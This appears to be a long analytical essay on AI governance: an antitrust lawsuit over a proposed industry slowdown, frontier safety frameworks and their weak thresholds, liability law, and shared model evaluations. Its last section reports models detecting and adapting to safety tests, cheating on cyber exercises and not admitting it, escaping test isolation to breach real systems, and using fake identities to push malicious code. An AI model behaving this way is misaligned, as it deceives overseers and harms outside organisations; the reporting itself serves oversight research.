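On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that the leading AI developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and called for industry-wide coordination to set limits. He also suggested that companies could then slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" (quoted in Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day.

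Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the competing companies agreed to restrain output and quality, in breach of the Sherman Act. The subscribers want treble damages for themselves and other paying users across the country, and an order ending the alleged agreement.

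Their theory of harm is unusual because nobody's subscription price went up. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. German car buyers could have made a similar complaint about exhaust systems.

The subscribers object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But a July 2026 statement cited in the complaint, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that pauses alone may lose customers while its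 rivals carry on and the danger remains.

By 3 October the companies had received the complaint but not answered it. The court had not yet certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December 2026.

The subscribers must prove both an agreement and a loss, and each presents an obvious difficulty. A chief executive who publicly endorses a rival's essay has not necessarily committed the company to anything, though the complaint also alleges that company representatives had met regularly since July and that an OpenAI executive confirmed three of the companies were working together. On loss, the subscribers concede in the complaint that any effect on products has not yet appeared, because models take months to develop.

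### A safety agreement or a cartel?

If the subscribers proved an agreement and a loss, safety would be a weaker defence for the companies than it might seem. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception for dangerous work. A defendant may argue that an agreement makes competition work better, for example by giving buyers a reliable way to compare products, but not that competition itself is the danger. The case for pacing AI development comes very close to arguing that competition is the danger.

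European law is somewhat more flexible. It can exempt an agreement that brings technical or economic benefits if consumers receive a fair share of them, the restriction is indispensable and real competition remains. The AI companies would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

One way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, drawn from the exhaust case, is to ask whether each company remains free to do better. A shared minimum, such as a promise not to release a model until it has passed a certain safety test, still lets companies compete to be safer, though it may slow a release as a side effect. An agreed limit on the pace of improvement is much closer to the carmakers' agreement on tank sizes, because it restricts what customers are paying for.

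But this question does not settle whether an agreement is good for the public. The carmakers' agreement limited technical development, and an AI slowdown agreement would too. The carmakers held back a precaution, which made cars dirtier, whereas the AI companies would hold back the capability they believe creates the danger, which might make the world safer. American competition law is badly suited to distinguishing the two because it focuses on competition in the market where the companies sell, and the benefits of avoiding an AI catastrophe would go to everyone, not just the companies' customers.

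There is still good reason to suspect a private agreement of this kind. Developing AI is extremely expensive, and a company that wants to spend less has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down too. Courts cannot easily tell this motive from sincere concern about safety, and in Allied Tube's case the jury found some of each. It is easier to judge how a limit was set. Companies have fewer chances to serve themselves when independent experts set the limit in public, on published evidence, and outsiders can challenge it than when the companies settle it in private.

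### The waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in the essay, which asked the government to help companies discuss safety, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a new law to start work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that both remarks are now in the complaint. The subscribers can use Amodei's to suggest that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's to suggest that they went ahead anyway.

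Each was partly right, because they may have had different activities in mind. Companies can already cooperate in many ways, as the Commission's advice to the German carmakers shows. Sharing a method for testing models or warning each other about a newly discovered fault would probably be lawful in most cases. An agreement on how fast to improve products is legally much riskier without an exemption.

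A 2015 American law provides a precedent for a narrow exemption. It allowed companies to exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law, but explicitly did not permit price-fixing. A similar exemption for AI could cover test results and incidents but not release dates or research budgets. That would help with the conversations Amodei mentioned, but not with the limits on progress that the essay also proposed.

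Congress may not agree even to that. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which safety discussions they consider lawful. That would make government lawsuits less likely, but it would not bind private plaintiffs like those who sued the AI companies.

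The safest route for the companies is to lobby for regulation together, because the *Noerr* doctrine protects joint lobbying from antitrust liability. They can propose to Congress the same limits that might be illegal for them to agree on among themselves. The doctrine protects them even if Congress does not act, but the limits would take effect only if Congress enacted them.

### Does the risk stop useful standards?

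Competition law does not seem to have stopped American industries from writing standards. Heidt's count of American standards for 1996 was almost three times the estimate that Cheit cites for 1983, the year after *Hydrolevel*. The two figures may cover different things, and nobody can count the standards that cautious lawyers prevented. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a severe deterrent effect, and they predate the protection of the 2004 Act.

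AI safety may be an exception. The boiler and electrical codes came from large organisations whose members included engineers, insurers, firefighters and officials as well as manufacturers. The leading AI developers are few and compete directly, so almost any agreement among them looks more like a cartel than those codes did. They also have millions of subscribers, so they could face a large treble-damages claim. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise against discussing a dangerous capability with a rival if the conversation could affect when either company releases a model.

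Much of that caution would be misplaced if the companies discussed only the danger and how to test for it. They could reduce the remaining legal risk by having an independent body collect the information and by not discussing release plans. ASME's experience suggests that such precautions can be simple, because ASME had no effective check on a chairman answering a letter he had helped to write.

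## Frontier AI safety frameworks and the bodies that write them

Each leading AI developer writes its own frontier AI safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. No organisation writes a common standard for the industry the way ASME does for boilers. But developers have borrowed from one another's frameworks, and lawmakers have begun to require them, so one company's mistake can still spread through the industry.

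### What exists in late 2026

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce the promises.

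The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a trade association for frontier AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes papers on how to write frameworks and test models, but members don't have to follow this guidance. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

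The most recent voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

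The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has more legal weight. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission approved it in August 2025. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and requires signatories to write a framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office and follow it. Companies don't have to sign, and Meta refused. But every developer that offers such a model in the EU must obey the AI Act, and following the code is an accepted way to show compliance.

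California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own policy | The developer | The developer, until it changes the policy | Its staff, its board and reviewers it selects | Criticism, unless a law applies |
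| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | Nobody legally | Nobody with formal powers | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | The Forum and its members | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| EU code | Experts chosen by the Commission | Signatories, through the AI Act | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
| SB 53 | The legislature, though developers fill in the content | Large developers | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

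### How one company's policy spreads

Anthropic always intended its policy to influence others. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its aim as offering "an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this influence is supposed to work. When recruits tell him they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

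Amodei is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's influence, but the idea of a published framework has clearly spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 now influences the frameworks in turn, because it requires each developer to explain how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". If several companies copy a weak threshold from one another, each can describe it as the consensus.

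The frameworks still differ a good deal, which gives one developer some chance of noticing a danger that another has missed. If the frameworks become more alike, that chance will shrink, and the developers will be more like the ten firms that shared one test.

### A threshold set too high

Much can depend on one definition in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026). A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches at least double its fastest previous sustained rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The second test is demanding because progress compounds. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying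 it by 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI had only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect runaway self-improvement. But it means AI could be doing most of a company's research, with few people able to check it, before anyone declared the threshold crossed. A model that could replace nine in ten researchers would not meet the replacement test either.

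Much of the rest of the policy depends on this definition. Anthropic's only firm promises to delay development apply to highly capable models. Its minimum requirement for outside review applies when a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public version of a risk report. If the threshold is too high, both protections take effect late. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can request a review earlier. A separate threshold covers AI systems that might sabotage the company's work, but Anthropic does not promise to delay development when a system crosses it.

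Anthropic concedes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If other developers adopted the same definition to avoid that difficulty, they would all be late to recognize when a model had crossed the threshold.

### A risk that everyone leaves out

The same threshold mentions research in energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to come first. None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework did track them, so the gap is not yet industry-wide.

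A broader omission is ordinary harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as everyday chatbot errors. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that hurt many people one at a time could fall outside this definition.

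A policy on catastrophic risks does not have to cover every risk, and Anthropic addresses others through its usage rules and other research. But outsiders may wrongly assume that the policy covers more than it does, just as website visitors could assume too much from TRUSTe's privacy seal.

### When a rival's carelessness loosens the rules

Some frameworks let a developer do less if a competitor is doing less. Anthropic promises to delay its highly capable models in two cases. If there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay for as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least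 as good as theirs.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody is close behind | Yes, until it has contained the risk or lost its lead |
| Some are close, and all have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| Some are close, and one has weak safeguards | No |
| It cannot tell how close or how careful they are | No |

Neither promise therefore applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it has not promised to.

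In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies whose customers can modify their models and add their own controls. A failing grade also doesn't prove that a company cannot contain a catastrophic risk. But if any of the three were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence that every competitor was careful.

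Under a further clause, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk", arguing that its own models add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

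In April 2025 OpenAI added a comparable clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its 2025 framework that some of its measures might depend on what other developers did.

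Together, these clauses could keep standards low after the original reason for lowering them has gone, even though each looks reasonable alone. Suppose a new company releases a highly capable model with poor safeguards. OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above the newcomer's level, and Anthropic's promises to delay do not apply. The newcomer then goes bankrupt. Anthropic still has a close competitor in OpenAI, whose safeguards may no longer count as strong. Unless OpenAI raises them again, Anthropic still has no duty to delay, and it can cite OpenAI's model when arguing that its own adds little risk.

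OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the careless competitor prevents a full race to the bottom, but the least careful company still determines the minimum standard. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better and costs no more. This encourages higher standards, though Anthropic need not delay a model while making that effort.

The argument from marginal risk is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, any of which could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The terrorist needs only one model, so each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change very little. If all three reason this way, none withdraws its model and the danger remains.

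The argument mostly fails if the danger is that a model will cause harm by itself, because one company's unsafe model does not make another's safer. If each of three models has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3%, and withdrawing one model cuts it to about 2%. A developer that cites its competitors should therefore have to show that withdrawing its own model would do little to reduce the danger.

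### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy did not depend on competitors in this way. The original version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

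Anthropic's main reason was that the public's safety depends on all developers. If Anthropic paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

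Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports. Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he identifies a problem with strict rules when the company running the test would lose money from a bad result. Possible solutions include making the rule flexible or having someone else run the test.

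In February, Anthropic also began requiring itself to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals on which it will grade its own progress. These give outsiders more to examine than the old promise did.

The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one careful company might achieve little. But any company in the race could make the same argument, and Anthropic gave up the promise even though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

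The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could correctly reply that the Seoul text let each company define those thresholds, but this also means the text required little.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky disputes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. But a promise that its author may withdraw at any time is a poor basis for a lawsuit, even if many people thought it was binding.

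### Who can hold Anthropic to its policy?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself has called dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the dropped commitments to pause were one of the Center's main charges. The signatories include Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster.

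They also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The charge that it weakened a pledge is correct, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic (2026) announced and explained in a post on its website.

The statement had no visible effect on investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, but that Anthropic had raised over $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety.

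Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company acted "proactively" and not because of any incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, so a company does not always lose its investors' support by being cautious.

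It is unclear whether outside pressure contributed to the delay. Amodei had called for slower development in September, well before the statement. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy before the share offering. The policy may therefore have played a role too. Anthropic itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

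Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The policy has had five new versions since February, and Anthropic need not publish a new version before the day it takes effect. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm reviews compliance about once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much as TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures without testing its implants.

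Shareholders also have limited power. Anthropic warned investors in its registration documents that they might struggle to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The structure may protect the company's mission from investors who want faster profits, but it also makes it harder for those who want more caution to challenge management. Shareholders could sue if Anthropic misled them about its safety practices, but the documents' more than 90 pages of risk warnings, including one about "existential risks to humanity", would make such a claim harder.

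California's attorney general can act if a developer breaks the framework it published under SB 53, but the developer may change that framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic handles SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy would not automatically break California law. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 1/80,000 of what Anthropic raised in November.

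A deception claim like the one against TRUSTe would probably fail against Anthropic over its dropped promise, because Anthropic withdrew the promise in public, whereas TRUSTe kept advertising yearly reviews that it had skipped. If Anthropic had secretly trained a model in breach of the old policy while still advertising that policy, regulators would have had a good case. The law can therefore punish a developer much more easily for lying about its framework than for weakening it.

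### The consent test applied to AI

No court appears to have decided whether those who write an AI safety framework are liable for a defect in it. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits over loss of control of AI systems, which may eventually produce such a ruling. Until then, any claim about how the earlier cases apply to these frameworks is a prediction.

Most of the subjects that AI frameworks cover, such as dangerous capabilities and model security, involve little personal data, so the ruling against IAB Europe does not directly apply to them. But some safeguards require a developer to monitor users' conversations, keep records of suspicious ones or vet people who want fewer restrictions. A body that told every developer which conversations to keep, in what format and who to share them with would start to resemble IAB Europe.

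The Frontier Model Forum has a purpose of its own, since it promotes its members' shared interest in being able to develop AI safely. As Van Quathem complained, almost any industry body would satisfy the purpose part of the joint-controller test. But the Forum has no binding rules, and developers can ignore its papers without breaching any obligation, so a claim that it is a joint controller would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if the Forum's exchange of threat information became a compulsory system for sharing details of suspicious users.

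The EU code comes closer to setting binding rules, because signatories must follow detailed procedures. But the experts who drafted it had no continuing power over signatories' data and no obvious purpose of their own in how that data is used. The Commission has power over signatories, but as a public regulator enforcing a law. A joint-controller claim against the experts or the Commission would probably fail under the present code, which leaves most decisions about users' data to the developer.

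Anthropic is the controller of much of its own users' data, whether or not it has a safety policy. If a competitor copies one of Anthropic's monitoring techniques, Anthropic does not become a controller of the competitor's data. The competitor did not have to copy the technique, and Anthropic cannot exclude the competitor from anything for using it badly.

### The negligence tests applied to AI

Negligence law fits better because it covers physical injury and does not depend on personal data. Suppose a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, and an injured survivor sues in the United States. The survivor argues that the developer released the model because it counted as safe under a defective framework.

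| What the courts considered | Frontier Model Forum | EU code | Anthropic, if its own model caused the harm | Anthropic, if a competitor copied its policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over the developer | Little | Strong, through the Commission | Complete | None |
| Invited reliance | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Delegated public power | Little | Strong | None | None |
| Knowledge of the danger | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible |
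| Probable result | Fails in most states | Fails against the authors | Duty likely, but breach and causation disputed | Fails in most states |

The Forum could raise the defence that worked for the tyre and roof-truss associations, which published advice and could not make anyone follow it. Many leading developers are based in California, where *N.N.V.* protects an association that takes a position in good faith while experts still disagree, as they do about dangerous AI capabilities. The survivor would have a better chance in Alabama, where *King* imposed a duty on an association simply for choosing to write a safety standard for consumers. Even there, the Forum could argue that it wrote for developers, whereas the pool institute had promised to study consumers' needs.

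SB 53's reference to industry consensus gives the Forum's papers some public weight, but much less than New Jersey gave the blood bank association. The Forum's greatest risk of liability probably comes from the information its members share about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. If the Forum learned from this information that a threshold it had recommended was unsafe, and neither changed it nor warned anyone, it would be in much the same position as the pool institute after Stone's report. A court that followed *Meneely* might find a duty. The survivor would still need evidence that the developer had relied on the Forum's paper, since large developers do much of their own research.

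The EU code has the opposite pattern. Signatories have good reason to rely on it, and the Commission can fine them, so most of the factors that led to liability in *Snyder* are present. But those factors apply to a public authority. An American court would be unlikely to hear a claim against the Commission. In the EU courts, a claimant would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, which is difficult to prove when officials had wide discretion over a technical question. The drafters are easier to sue in principle, but they never controlled a developer, and the Commission had to approve their text. The code is closer to the British government's fire guidance than to a private standard, and nobody obtained a judgment against the government over that guidance.

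The survivor would have a much better chance against a signatory. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following the code would be good but not conclusive evidence that the developer took care. Some laws give compliance more weight.

Anthropic's position depends on whose model caused the injury. If it was Anthropic's own, the survivor would not need the special rules for standard setters, because the company designed the model and decided to release it. The survivor could use the policy to help show that the danger was foreseeable, since Anthropic lists chemical and biological weapons among the main risks it tests for. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge publicly when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as risky. Such an admission could be as damaging in court as Stone's report was.

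The survivor would still have to prove carelessness and causation. Anthropic could point to its tests and safeguards, and to the attacker's own crime. It might also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another company's model. This marginal-risk argument would probably be less persuasive in court than in a risk report, because courts usually hold a careless party responsible for the harm it caused, even if somebody else might have caused the same harm later.

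If a competitor had copied Anthropic's threshold, the survivor could cite Anthropic's wish to set an example and Amodei's account of getting other companies to follow. This is weak evidence that Anthropic invited others to rely on its threshold. The blood bank association told hospitals and patients that they could trust its procedures, while Anthropic offered inspiration to well-funded competitors that it had no power over and that could test their own models. The claim would probably fail unless Anthropic had discovered that its threshold was dangerously wrong, knew that others were relying on it and kept quiet.

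A developer worried about liability might therefore write vaguer risk reports or withhold more of them from the public. This would be a poor defence against claims over its own models, because a court can ask what a manufacturer should have known as well as what it admitted. It might work better against claims over other developers' models, where actual knowledge matters more.

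## Shared AI evaluations: tests that miss dangers and tests that do damage

To apply its safety framework, a developer must measure what its models can do and tend to do. Many developers now rely on the same outside testers, software and methods for this. Two serious problems with these tests became clear in 2026. Models often suspected they were being tested, which makes a good result hard to trust, and during some tests they attacked real organisations.

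### From training to release

Testers measure a model's dangerous capabilities by giving it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. For biological weapons, a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, to see how much it raises their success rate. For cyberattacks, testers often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Developers reduce the model's safeguards for these exercises because testers can't learn much about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try.

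Alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to deceive someone, break a rule or sabotage its work. Testers put the model in an invented situation and record what it does. The tests produce too many transcripts for people to read, so other AI models review most of them. The developer compares the results with the thresholds in its framework and usually publishes a summary, called a system card, when it releases the model.

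A few outside organisations do some of this work, and they test models from competing companies. METR, a non-profit research group, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tests models from both companies. It maintains Inspect, an evaluation toolkit, and in June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its own tests for anyone to use.

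Developers choose whether to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model in September without sending it to the institute, which it had never done before.

Even a simple shared test can contain mistakes that nobody notices for years. Developers used to report their models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam published in 2020. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. These errors did little harm, because every company faced the same faulty questions and mostly used the scores for comparison. A similar error in a test for a dangerous capability could lead several companies to release models they should have held back.

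### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can suspect a test and still do what it would otherwise have done, so this figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could hide harmful behaviour. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see the harmful behaviour in only 0.4% of their runs (4% × 10%), rather than the 10% they would see if suspicion had no effect. Testers could compare the runs in which the model suspected a test with those in which it did not, but only 40 of every 1,000 runs would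 be in the second group.

Models also do not always mention when they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified fewer evaluations (72%) but mentioned its awareness more often (11%). Researchers who rely on what a model writes will therefore miss much of this awareness.

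Anthropic also has an investigator review each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

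In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its conclusions that test awareness may be more common than it believes. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic considers real-world behaviour harder to predict because Mythos 5.2 so often voices suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic still rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

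cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because without that estimate a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results. The direction is not obvious either. A model that thinks it is being watched may behave better than usual, but a model that thinks the people around it are simulated may see no reason to be careful.

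### One weakness, many developers

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested. One reason is that a test's simulated tools and data may not match each other the way real ones would.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic and dates back to at least 2025. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined a model from Meta using linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and they correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests, so the model already represented those evaluations as artificial.

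Developers that all use staged situations can therefore get the same false reassurance, like the ten firms that shared one test. Hiring another evaluator helps only if that evaluator uses a different method.

The methods for checking test results have common weaknesses too. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber exercises, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating at all. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of the distortion caused by test awareness. It significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

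AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Evaluators have less time for this review when developers release models quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

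Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, adds that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they know they are being tested. If so, a falling rate of detected awareness would not necessarily mean that models recognize tests less often.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no others as serious.

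| Where it happened | Internet access | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test environment | Models escaped from isolation | Breach of Hugging Face |
| Exercises that one outside partner built for Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Four incidents involving real organisations |
| AISI's cyber tests | Allowed on purpose | Actions against real people, with no evidence of resulting harm |
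| Anthropic's evaluations and internal use | Live access to websites | Unintended actions, with what Anthropic calls minimal impact |

The same partner built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Android Authority identifies the partner in the July cases as Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. This is a clear example of a shared defect, since one supplier's mistake affected four different models.

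In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials exposed by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers edited the record to make the real internet easier to recognise, Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

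Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports a separate incident at AISI. The institute reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found 10 in which a model had acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer did not accept it. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

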